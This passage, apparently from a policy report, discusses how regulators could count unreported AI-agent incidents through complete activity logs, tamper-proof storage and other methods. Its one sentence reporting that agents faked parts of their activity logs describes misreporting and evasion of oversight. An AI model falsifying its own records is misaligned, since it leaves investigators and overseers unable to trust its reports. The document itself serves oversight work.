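- the model version, instructions, reasoning and actions for each task;
- a description of the tools the agent could use and the limits on them;
- a list of every incident the developer noticed, including those it decided not to report, with the date it first noticed each one.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep detailed records and give them to investigators on request. They group what investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. METR also wants investigators to be able to interview staff and rerun the models. Interviews and reruns would help explain an incident, but an authority that only wants to count incidents could start with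 the logs.

Reviewers need to know that the logs are complete. Anthropic's July search missed a set of test records that contained a fourth break-in, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Developers should store a copy of the logs where agents cannot change it. The authority should investigate any gap, since air-quality monitors stop recording suspiciously often on days when pollution is high.

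The other methods cannot yet be used for frontier developers. Matching lists would require a source of reports independent of the developers and the press. Feinstein's approach requires many inspections by different people, and only a handful of organisations can inspect a frontier developer. Share prices may hardly react to a single break-in at a company as large as Google.

Researchers can't estimate from current sources what share of incidents at AI developers goes unreported, whether that share is rising, or which developer hides the most. Even a thorough review of logs would miss models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no record of what those models do. An authority would have to rely on reports from people who run these models or are harmed by them.
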